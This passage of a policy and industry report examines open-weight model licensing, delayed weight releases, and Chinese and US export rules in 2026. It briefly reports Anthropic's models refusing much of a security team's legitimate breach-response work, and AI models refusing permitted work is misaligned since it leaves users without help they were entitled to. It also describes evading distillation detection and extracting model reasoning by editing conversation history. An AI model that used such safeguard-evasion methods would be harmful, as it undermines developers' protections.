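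Mistral itself gives a different reason, that customers want control. Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, says in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) that "business continuity" was the top request from banks, manufacturers and other regulated companies. They worry about losing access to closed models. This happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026, when a US export-control directive forced the company to suspend two models for nearly three weeks. Stock argues that nobody can cut off access this way once a model's weights are public. Nolan also reports that Hugging Face's security team switched to an open model from Z.ai while responding to a breach in July, because Anthropic's models refused much of the work.

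These are good reasons for a customer to want its own copy of the weights, but Mistral can supply one without publishing anything. Willison (2025) pointed out that customers could run the closed Mistral Medium 3 on their own machines, with as few as four chips. A bank with such a copy is about as safe from a foreign government's order as one that downloaded its model from Hugging Face. Public weights also give customers some protection if Mistral fails or declines to renew a contract, and let them try the model before talking to a salesperson. The demand for control therefore better explains why Mistral gives weights to customers than why it publishes them.

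Like Alibaba, Mistral can also earn money from a model it gives away when people run that model on its computers. In September 2026, Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announced a €3 billion funding round led by Samsung and described a business that combines models, computing capacity and finished products. Euronews (2026) reports that Mistral is spending €4 billion on data centres, that Microsoft has agreed to fund some of the capacity, and that Mistral expects to pass a billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year.

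Mistral's licence for Large 4 requires any company that sells hosted access to models, or has an affiliate that does, to get a separate agreement before using Large 4 commercially (Cornelißen, 2026, *Mistral Large 4*). Moonshot requires this only of groups with more than $20 million in revenue. A five-person hosting company in Hamburg could therefore sell access to Kimi K3 without an agreement, but would need one to sell access to Mistral's European model. Internal use is free, and so is building the model into particular features of a product. The licence doesn't specify how freely a product's users may prompt the model before it counts as hosting.

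Mistral says that under its approach, customers are never locked into a single vendor's pricing or availability. That holds for customers who can run Large 4 themselves, but the standard version needs eight Nvidia B300 chips. Everyone else has to buy from Mistral or from a host that has Mistral's permission. At launch, these customers could choose between several services, including Microsoft's and Nvidia's. The permission requirement therefore hasn't created a monopoly, but it lets Mistral decide who can compete with it to host the model.

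### Zhipu

Zhipu, the Beijing company that calls itself Z.ai abroad, followed almost the same path. In March 2023 it published ChatGLM-6B, a small model that researchers could use for free, and it raised about 2.5 billion yuan that year from Alibaba, Tencent and others. In January 2024 it released its flagship, GLM-4, only through an API. It went back to releasing its flagships openly in July 2025, with GLM-4.5 under the MIT licence, and kept that licence for GLM-5 in February 2026 and GLM-5.2 in June.

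Zhipu and Mistral closed their flagship models within two months of each other and reopened them within five months of each other. They had different investors, customers and governments, so their life cycles probably don't explain the similar timing. Both faced the same competition from free models, which was weak in early 2024 and much stronger after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

Zhipu still works hard for attention. On August 20, 2026, a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter and the coding tool OpenCode without a developer's name. On its first day it became OpenRouter's most used model. Six days later Zhipu said it had made the model and published the weights as GLM-5.3-Flash. TMTPost's *免费的代价* ("The Price of Free", 2026) reports that the test drew more than 500,000 users and 13 million sessions, and that Zhipu paid for all the computing. Zhipu had done the same with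 GLM-5 in February, and Xiaomi, Ant and Meituan have also tested models this way. Users judge an anonymous model without prejudice about where it comes from, and if they dislike it, the developer can withdraw it quietly.

Zhipu released GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence, and TMTPost attributes this choice to how the company makes money. In the first half of 2026, Zhipu earned 86.5% of its revenue from its API and developer platform. Free copies get more programmers used to its models, and some of them become API customers. A developer that relies on other companies to host its models would miss out on that income, so it has to write a charge into the licence.

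That explanation does not fit two cases well. Moonshot earns more than 70% of its revenue from its API, by TMTPost's own account, yet it charges hosts for K3. Zhipu released the larger GLM-5.3 under its stricter custom licence in the same month as Flash, so the same source of income went with two different licences.

Price explains the difference better. Flash costs a tenth as much as GLM-5.3 on Zhipu's Chinese API, so Zhipu loses much less on each Flash token that a customer gets elsewhere. Alibaba draws a similar line between its small models and its flagships. But Zhipu reported that Flash scored 57 on Artificial Analysis' index as it stood in August, just behind Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3. Zhipu therefore released something close to the best open-weight model, with almost no conditions, just after its annualised revenue had grown by 60% in two months. Under the simple life cycle, it should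 have stopped making such releases long before then.

### MiniMax and Reflection

MiniMax, a Shanghai company known for its chatbot and video apps, moved in the opposite direction, from closed releases to open ones. It sold closed models in 2023 and 2024, and Alibaba led a $600 million investment in the company in March 2024. In January 2025 it published its first large open-weight models, the MiniMax-01 series. Its founder, Yan Junjie, said that openness would improve the company's technical reputation and speed up its progress. So MiniMax also used open releases to seek attention, but only after it had customers and money. Its apps probably helped make this possible, since someone who downloads a language model doesn't also get a popular video app.

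MiniMax's licences became looser and then much tighter. It released M1 under Apache 2.0 in June 2025 and M2 under MIT that October, but released M3 on June 12, 2026 under its own "community licence". TMTPost reports that the $20 million threshold applies to yearly revenue from the product or service. Even businesses below the threshold must display "Built with MiniMax M3" and notify MiniMax once, while Moonshot asks nothing of small businesses that use K3. MiniMax has promised to keep releasing the weights of its frontier models, but it could still make the terms stricter with each release.

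MiniMax also sells custom work based on its open models. In September 2026 HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched an Arabic model that it had commissioned from MiniMax. The model is based on M3, with further training on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text. HUMAIN could have downloaded M3 and tried this itself, but it evidently preferred to pay MiniMax. This suggests that a developer can demonstrate its skills by releasing weights for free and still sell those skills to customers.

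Reflection, an American start-up, had to promise openness before it had a model. Two former DeepMind researchers founded it in 2024, and it first built coding agents for businesses. In October 2025 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $8 billion, with Nvidia as lead investor, to build open models in the United States. It hoped to release the first in early 2026. It unveiled that model, Beam, on October 5, when its chief executive argued that "the only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open" (Constantin (2026), in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). Eleven days later it released the weights and its recipes for the later stages of training (Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*).

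Beam has 501 billion weights and is well behind the leaders. In Reflection's own comparison, it scored 44% on the coding test DeepSWE, against 61% for GLM-5.3. Marshall (2026) explains in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that the company is marketing Beam's efficiency, on the theory that businesses care about the cost of a finished task and Beam needs fewer tokens to finish one. But Beam may be unable to complete harder tasks. It scored 3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 41% for Large 4, according to figures Mistral published in October.

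Reflection is too young to show whether it would close a successful model. Doing so would pose an unusual problem, because investors funded the company to build open models. Nvidia sells chips, so it has a reason to tolerate losses at Reflection, but it could stop funding the company if its own Nemotron models served the same purpose.

### Companies that closed and didn't recover

Looking only at today's open developers understates the life cycle, because it misses some start-ups that closed their models and then fell behind. The investor Kai-Fu Lee founded 01.AI in 2023. That November, the company published the well-regarded Yi-34B, and investors already valued the company at more than $1 billion. In 2024 it sold its best models, Yi-Large and Yi-Lightning, only through an API. Early in 2025 Lee gave up training very large models, and the company turned to building business software on DeepSeek's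 models.

Baichuan, another Chinese start-up founded in 2023, published the weights of several models in its first year, then withheld those of its flagship starting with Baichuan 3 in January 2024. It later stopped competing in general-purpose models to concentrate on medicine, where it began publishing weights again.

Both companies followed the life cycle, as did Mistral and Zhipu in the same period. Closing their models didn't protect any of them for long, because within about a year DeepSeek and Alibaba were giving away models that could replace most of what the four companies sold. Mistral and Zhipu had enough money to keep training models and returned to open releases, while 01.AI and Baichuan moved into other business.

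The life cycle therefore describes fairly well why a company is tempted to close its models, but leaves out what makes closing profitable. To profit from closing, a start-up needs a model that customers can't match for free, and in 2025 hardly any start-up outside the leading closed laboratories had one. This suggests that an open start-up is most likely to close again when it gets far ahead of the other open developers. Mistral isn't near that position, since Large 4 still trails several Chinese open-weight models.

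The stricter licences of 2026 let start-ups avoid choosing between open and closed releases. A start-up that charges other companies to host its model, or bars them from hosting it, keeps most of the attention that open weights bring and loses fewer sales. This probably won't drive many users away, since Lambert thinks licences haven't so far determined which models people adopt.

### Announcing first and publishing later

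Developers can also keep some of the benefits of a closed model by selling access to a model for a while before they release its weights.

| Model | Announced | Weights released | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July 16 | July 27 | 11 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 3 | August 12 | 9 |
| GLM-5.3 | August 14 | about August 28 | about 14 |
| Beam | October 5 | October 16 | 11 |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 6 | October 29 | 23 |
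| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 23 | November 4 | 12 |

The dates for GLM-5.3 come from the US standards agency NIST, as reported in EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Lambert dates the release to August 18, but this is probably the announcement date, since Lambert's date for Kimi K3, July 16, is the day Moonshot announced it. If so, the two sources disagree by four days about when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, and only NIST gives a date for the release of the weights.

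A delay is worth more if a model's sales fade quickly. Suppose daily API sales halve every h days, and that d days pass before the weights come out. Then:

share of lifetime sales made before the weights are out = 1 − 2^(−d ÷ h)

If a model makes half of its lifetime sales in its first 60 days (h = 60), an 11-day delay covers 12% of those sales and Mistral's 23-day delay covers 23%. The 66 days between Meta's promise to open Muse Spark 1.2 and the actual release would cover 53%. A delay therefore has to last about two months to protect most of a model's revenue.

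Revenue doesn't seem to have been Mistral's main reason for waiting to release the weights. Its list prices during the preview started at $1.36 per million input tokens and $4.18 per million output tokens, and had fallen by about half by the time it released the weights. Artificial Analysis had found the preview more than four times as expensive per task as open models of similar ability, according to Nolan, so it was poor value for customers who could wait.

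In its announcement on October 6, Mistral said it needed the time for testing. It gave security companies, other approved partners and public authorities a version with lighter moderation and more hacking ability to test. Mistral also kept training the model before releasing the weights. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28% to 41%.

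Safety concerns remained after the testing. Cornelißen writes that Mistral had noticed since the preview that the model could make it easier to attack other people's systems, and that the company planned to strengthen its safeguards over the following months. Those changes won't apply to copies that people have already downloaded.

Safety may also explain Z.ai's two-week wait. The company said GLM-5.3's hacking abilities had advanced faster than it expected in the later stages of training. Anthropic's tests suggest the concern was justified: GLM-5.3 carried out a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, nearly as many as Claude Mythos Preview's 56. But the wait also gave Z.ai time to prepare hosting companies and sell more tokens, and the dates alone aren't enough to separate these motives.

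A less creditable advantage of announcing early is that the developer gets praise for openness before anyone can read the terms. On the day Mistral announced Large 4, its documentation listed both the weights and the licence as "Coming soon" (Le Recul, *Mistral Large 4*, 2026), while the announcement used the term "open-weight" six times. The previous flagship had an Apache 2.0 licence, so a hosting company might reasonably have expected the same licence and made plans it then had to drop. Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026) did report that Mistral would write its own licence, but the company hadn't shown the terms.

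Waiting to release weights can also backfire. Reflection and Mistral published their scores in early October, but Lambert points out that Meta released the weights of a smarter model before either of them had released theirs. Reflection's Beam was the best-publicised new American open model for ten days, but nobody could download it in that time. Its weights came out a day after Meta's, too late to be the best from an American company.

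### What a stock-market listing has changed

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on January 8 and 9, 2026, raising roughly $560 million and $620 million. Both companies have kept releasing the weights of their flagship models since then, though public shareholders might dislike free copies of a product their company sells. Zhipu has released GLM-5, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and MiniMax has released M3.

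Zhipu's shares rose more than 38% on the day in February when it revealed that the anonymous model Pony Alpha was its GLM-5. The jump shows that an open release need not frighten investors, but it doesn't prove that they valued open weights, because they learned that day both who had built the model and that programmers liked it.

MiniMax tightened its licences in June and Zhipu in August, after both had gone public. Moonshot and Mistral made similar changes in July and October while they were still private, so pressure to earn more from hosting companies seems to have affected developers across the industry, whether or not they had public shareholders. Zhipu still released Flash under the MIT licence less than two weeks after launching GLM-5.3.

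Listing has made that pressure easier to see, because investors can now check Zhipu's accounts for how much it depends on its API. The API business brought in 825 million yuan in the first half of 2026, about 28 times as much as a year earlier. Such fast growth has given shareholders little reason to complain about free copies of the models. They may complain when growth slows, but neither company has yet been through a slowdown as a listed developer of open models.

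## Chinese government policy on open releases

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, has no doubt that Beijing could stop them by law or by other means. He infers that officials saw no unacceptable risk in DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, since they allowed all three to be released. In October 2026 the government proposed export rules under which developers would need a licence to publish their largest models, but would get one almost automatically.

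### Why Beijing has favoured open models

China is short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng told DeepSeek's investors in May that the country had 5% as much as the United States, which put it two years behind. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion. They see open weights as a way to make up part of the gap, because developers around the world then improve Chinese models. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, also connects China's emphasis on open development with American chip controls. But foreign developers mostly adapt finished models and don't train new Chinese ones, so openness probably does more to spread Chinese models than to improve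 them.

Open release also helps Chinese chip makers, which can tune their hardware to any popular model whose weights are public. DeepSeek's work on Huawei's Ascend chips is the clearest example so far.

Influence abroad is another motive. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body meant to help developing countries catch up in AI. Cheung and Wang compare it with the development bank that China set up a decade earlier, except that the main benefit is access to models, which Chinese companies have already given away. They quote Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, who expects countries that take the models to "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares the approach to Huawei's in telecoms and expects China to sell the products around the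 free weights. Free weights create less dependence on China than a telephone network does, though, because a ministry in Nairobi that downloads Qwen can run it on American chips in an American cloud and keep its copy if relations with China worsen.

Webster mentions that China also benefits when cheap open models undercut the prices of the American companies that US chip controls are supposed to keep ahead.

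Beijing also has a security reason to support open releases. A Chinese bank, ministry or army unit with its own copy of the weights can run a model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut it off. But developers could meet this need by delivering weights privately, as Mistral has done for some customers.

Chinese companies have their own reasons for releasing models openly, which makes the government's influence hard to measure. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that Americans "just don't accept your API" if it comes from a Chinese company, so Zhipu has to be open to reach them. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) judged that state support had contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open-weight models but was not the only cause, and warned that this support might not continue.

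### Xi's speech and the July talks

Chinese leader Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) quotes him urging the audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Some observers took this as a decision to back open weights whatever the risks.

Webster thinks they misread the speech. Xi set out four views on AI, and in the one after openness he called for greater awareness of risk and for secure, controllable AI. He closed by asking for better measures against loss of control. Chinese leaders have paired development with security in this way since at least 2014, and Webster concludes that the government wants both and hasn't yet decided how to balance them.

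Xi's term for open source was also vague. It dates from a 2017 plan, before today's language models existed. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* points out that Chinese doesn't distinguish open source from open weights, and that the state news agency used the term in March for chip designs. Beijing could therefore stop the release of some models without contradicting the speech.

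Reuters reported on July 7 that Chinese officials had already talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). According to Cheung and Wang, officials at these meetings also suggested treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) draws a parallel with Washington's brief controls on Anthropic's models in June, imposed because of the models' hacking abilities. Two weeks later, the Financial Times reported that the Ministry of Commerce was consulting companies about controls on models, training data and chip designs (TechRepublic, *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, 2026).

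These meetings were probably part of the work on the October rules. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) that officials began preparing the draft in the first half of the year and consulted leading companies. Two lawyers who took part told Yuyuan Tantian that the text had changed over several months and reflected many of the companies' requests. If this is right, Xi praised open source while his ministries were drafting export controls, and the companies softened those controls somewhat. The July reports were about restricting overseas access in general, whereas the October draft does not restrict API access.

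### What might turn officials against open weights

Webster considers it unlikely that open models will frighten the Communist Party by helping dissidents, though people often guess that they will. Anyone trying to reach many people online in China has to pass identity checks and surveillance, with or without AI, and running a top model privately takes hardware that can cost millions of dollars.

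He takes cyberattacks more seriously. In August he asked whether officials would accept an open Chinese model as capable as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had first restricted to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, had told Shen in July that China might find such models too dangerous to release, "especially in open form" (Shen, 2026, *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy*).

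Z.ai provided something close to this test within two weeks of Webster's article, when it published the weights of GLM-5.3. The model completed an attack in Anthropic's evaluations nearly as often as Mythos Preview. The weights were still available for download in late October, according to EconoTimes. Beijing evidently tolerates more than Witzke feared, or its officials didn't know how capable the model was until it was too late to matter.

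One reason to tolerate open releases, according to Webster, is that a model is only one part of an attack. Anthropic's well-known discovery of software flaws also took a skilled team and a great deal of computing power, and an attacker who has both may not need to wait for a better open model. A Zhipu engineer interviewed by Cheung and Wang went further, saying that publishing weights changes little because hardly anyone except the United States can run the biggest models at a threatening scale. That argument is getting weaker, since Epoch AI's Firefox attacks with GLM-5.3 cost about $1,000 each, which many criminals can afford.

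A biological or chemical weapon made with a model's help could also change Chinese officials' minds about open releases, even if it were only a laboratory demonstration. But they might decide it was enough to require developers to remove dangerous training data or make models refuse dangerous requests.

China's lag behind the leading American companies also gives its officials some comfort. If AI systems start to behave dangerously, Americans will probably encounter the problem first, and Beijing can then block or alter the Chinese models that are about to reach the same level. The lag in cyber capabilities is four to seven months, which leaves time for an emergency order but not for much legislation, so rules that already exist when the problem appears would be far more useful.

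### The draft catalogue

China keeps a list of technologies whose export it controls. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains the three levels of control. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, and they need a licence to export restricted ones. They may freely export anything not on the list, but must still register the contract.

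On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed in Announcement No. 48 to add 40 technologies to the list (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. Fourteen of the 40 would be prohibited and 26 restricted. The table gives the main AI items as described by the Ministry of Commerce, by Yuyuan Tantian and by 荣智慧 in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), published in the magazine 南风窗.

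| | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | those trained on China's "core data" | those trained on "important data", or above one of three thresholds |
| AI agents | high-performing agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | agents above set performance levels |
| Cyber tools | generating and mutating malicious code | finding vulnerabilities with AI |
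| Hardware | none | AI chip design, fast links between chips in large clusters |

"Core data" and "important data" are categories in Chinese data law, and core data is the more sensitive. Regardless of size, a model trained on core data could not be exported, while one trained on ordinary web pages could be exported with a licence.

The cyber items may already be affecting what developers train. Moonshot and Alibaba removed hacking data from the training data for the flagship models they launched in the month or so after the draft. They may have just been worried about misuse, but a developer whose model writes malicious code very well might also fear that officials would class it with the prohibited tools, for which no licence exists.

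### Which models the thresholds catch

By 荣智慧's account, a large model is restricted if it meets any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (weights)
- its capabilities rank in the global top ten

Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion weights each, are over the size limit, as are Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max and Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion weights, but 荣智慧 thought the policy would have covered it because of its ranking.

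The limit on training is probably the least important for Chinese open models. A common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × weights active per token × training tokens

K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion weights per token, so Moonshot would have to train it on 10^26 ÷ (6 × 104 billion), or roughly 160 trillion, tokens to reach the training limit. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion. The rule leaves out some later training, but the gap is more than tenfold. Chinese developers pass the size limit long before the training limit because their models use only a small share of their weights for each token.

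A developer could avoid the size limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion weights, but a good model couldn't avoid the ranking limit so easily. The ranking limit is also the only threshold that adjusts automatically, since a model drops out once ten better ones exist. How many Chinese models it covers depends on which ranking officials use and whether they count every version of Claude, GPT and Gemini separately. Together, the size and ranking limits should cover nearly any Chinese model that could lead the open frontier, but not small ones such as Qwen3.8 27B.

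### What the draft does to an open release

Two concessions soften the export restriction for open models. The announcement excludes technology that is already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. New open releases get an automatic licence, and the ministry's spokesperson said on the day of the draft that the aim was basically to allow exports as soon as the exporter reports them. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) drew the same distinction between past and future releases.

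Suppose a Chinese company has a restricted model with 2.5 trillion weights. The draft would treat its options as follows.

| What the company does | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Sells access from China through an API, website or app | not covered |
| Publishes the weights | automatic licence |
| Lets people abroad go on using weights it has already published | not covered |
| Runs the unpublished model on its own cloud abroad | can get an automatic licence |
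| Gives the unpublished weights to a foreign company to run | licence needed, with no automatic route mentioned |

The last row could cause practical trouble, because Moonshot would probably need an ordinary licence to send weights abroad before publication so that hosts such as Modal can prepare. Apart from that, the draft favours open models over closed ones. Moonshot needs no permission to have a model run in Virginia once it has published the model, whereas Alibaba would need a licence to put Qwen4-Max on a foreign company's computers. So the draft gave Alibaba no obvious reason to keep Qwen4-Max closed.

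It is less clear what counts as open source. 荣智慧 treats the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max as exempt, although their licences require large hosts to sign separate agreements. Officials could later decide that such models aren't open source, or that the separate agreements are themselves exports.

### Registration, already in force

The licences will apply only when the ministries adopt the final list. Until then companies have a lighter duty, which took effect on October 16. Before exporting any technology in the draft, they must register on a ministry website, and this includes exports they had begun but not finished. The duty covers:

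- transferring ownership of a technology abroad
- licensing Chinese technology for use abroad
- a change that puts a foreign party in control of the technology
- anything else the ministry specifies by notice

A company must state who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what expected price. It judges for itself whether its technology is on the list. The announcement requires registration but has no provision about waiting for approval.

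On October 22 Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. English-language reports made this sound like a permit. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) translates the post as saying that the companies obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". The Chinese post says they completed the registration and then completed the open release and the licensing abroad, which is closer to filing a form and going ahead. Neither company had replied to Reuters, so the claim rests on Yuyuan Tantian alone, an account with an interest in calming foreign customers. DeepSeek published an update to V4.1-Flash and its DeepInfer software that month, and it may have registered either one.

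Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro on November 4 provided better evidence. The model was well over the size limit, and the registration requirement had been in force for 19 days. It is unclear whether Moonshot registered, but nobody stopped the release.

The ministries took comments until November 15 and don't appear to have published a final list by early December. The wait is in line with the previous revision, translated in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), which went out for comment in January 2025 and took effect that July. At the same pace, the AI rules would take effect in spring 2027, and registration would continue until then.

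### Protection or a switch

The draft can be read as protecting open releases. Officials wrote an exemption and an automatic licence for them, apparently after listening to the companies. A developer in Hangzhou that used to rely on official silence would have a written rule to cite. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, presents the revision as routine and narrowly targeted.

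The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the automatic licence for open-source publication as a warning. It says Beijing isn't stopping open releases now but "is making clear that it can". Because publication still requires a licence, officials would only have to remove it from the list of automatic cases to stop a release. The spokesperson said the ministries would keep adjusting the catalogue.

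Beijing could already stop a release, so registration would mostly give officials more time to act. When Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents that had moved to Singapore, regulators began an investigation within two weeks. They prohibited the deal the following April, and Manus withdrew from it in August. Regulators could take eight months because an acquisition can be reversed. Nobody can recall weights that have been copied to thousands of hard drives, so officials who want to stop a release have to know about it in advance, and registration gives them that notice.

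Both readings therefore fit the text. Its drafters probably want open releases to continue but also want a way to stop an individual model that alarms them. Chinese scholars have proposed stricter rules. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested simple filing for basic open-source technology, export controls with a security assessment for frontier technology, and in principle no open release of technology central to national security. The draft resembles this plan but gives frontier models an automatic licence instead of requiring an assessment. If the final list adds an assessment, the reading of the rules as a switch for stopping releases will become much more plausible, even before the government stops one.

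Releases that go ahead unblocked are only weak evidence that China's rules are meant to protect open releases. Suppose officials would block 1% of large open releases if the rules are meant to protect them, and 10% if the rules are meant to keep open the option of stopping them. Each release that goes ahead then favours the first explanation by a factor of only 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1, and five in a row favour it by about 1.6. A single blocked release would favour the second explanation by a factor of 10.

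The most informative case would be a model whose developer has promised the weights by a certain date and which officials have reason to fear, for example because it is clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.3. If it gets its licence within days, the protection is real. If the weights are late or never come while the API stays on sale, officials have probably intervened, though the developer might blame testing or a change of strategy. The promise helps to rule out a commercial explanation. DeepSeek has made no such promise for V4.1-Pro, so if that model stays closed, it will remain unclear whether officials intervened. Moonshot's next flagship would be a better test, because the company published the weights of its last two within two weeks.

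## United States policy on open models

The Chinese government can order Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek not to publish a model. The US government lacks that power, but it can restrict Americans' use of Chinese models, limit Chinese developers' access to computing power, and encourage or discourage American companies that might publish models. In 2026 US officials often talked about restricting the use of Chinese models, but their biggest new rule was about computing power.

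| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on using Chinese open-weight models | discussed in July, not adopted |
| Trade blacklisting over distillation | discussed, no listings by mid-October |
| Licence to ship advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in any country | in force since November 2023 |
| Licence for chips in data centres that rent them to Chinese companies | in force since November 19, 2026 |
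| Law extending export controls to rented computing | passed the House, not the Senate |
| Government access to top American models before release | voluntary, terms unpublished |

### The debate over a ban

Kimi K3, which Moonshot unveiled on July 16, 2026, started the debate. The Wire China noted that within a day it had replaced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the top of a closely watched ranking for front-end coding, a first for a Chinese model. Zhang (2026), in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, cited a July 20 Axios report that K3 had revived attempts by parts of the Trump administration to impose de facto bans on foreign open models. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, wrote that the officials' stated concern was cybersecurity and that a ban on files anyone can download would be nearly impossible to enforce.

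Officials also considered steps short of a ban. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists limits on government purchases, regulatory pressure and security warnings. These could achieve much of what a ban would, since a bank that reads an official warning about Kimi will probably choose another model, but they would hardly affect a hobbyist or a criminal.

On July 22, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies, and had used GB300s in Thailand, probably for training (Stan, 2026, *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3*). He also accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build K3, using an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection.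 *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Moonshot and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

The hardware accusation covers two acts. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, exporters have needed a licence since 2023 to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to another country. Supplying Moonshot with its own GB300 servers without a licence would therefore break the rules. Renting time on someone else's servers in Thailand was much less clearly illegal in July, which is why the government wrote a new rule in November.

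Distillation probably explains only part of K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). Within days the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw it for nearly three weeks, so customers had had access for only about two and a half weeks when Moonshot unveiled K3. That is long enough to collect answers for the last stages of training, but not to build a 2.8-trillion-weight model from them. Moonshot may have distilled older American models for longer. Anthropic can look for signs of this in its own records, which outsiders can't see.

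The main threat against Moonshot was the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. The Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to it in 2025. The list controls what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it, so *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* overstates its reach in saying that listing would effectively block American access to a laboratory's technology. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and Hugging Face's security team still used one of its models in July 2026. Listing could hurt Moonshot more, because it depends on agreements with American hosts such as Amazon, which might not want to do technical work with a blacklisted partner.

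The debate ended without a formal decision. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government hadn't blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation or issued a general policy on the practice. Zhou describes a looser mix of procurement bans, support for American open models and technical defences by the closed laboratories. The difficulty of enforcement and opposition from American industry probably helped prevent a ban, and Donald Trump's wish to protect a trade truce with China may have helped too.

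Anthropic's defences may have done more to hinder distillation than any threat from Washington. In October the company reported industrial-scale attempts to distil Claude. It then stopped users from editing conversation history, a technique that had helped them extract the model's reasoning. According to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, partly because such safeguards had improved.

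### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in other countries, a gap the November rule is meant to close. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued the rule, but according to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it.

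The Treasury and Commerce departments had been quarrelling over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (Tang, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been slow to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia followed scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

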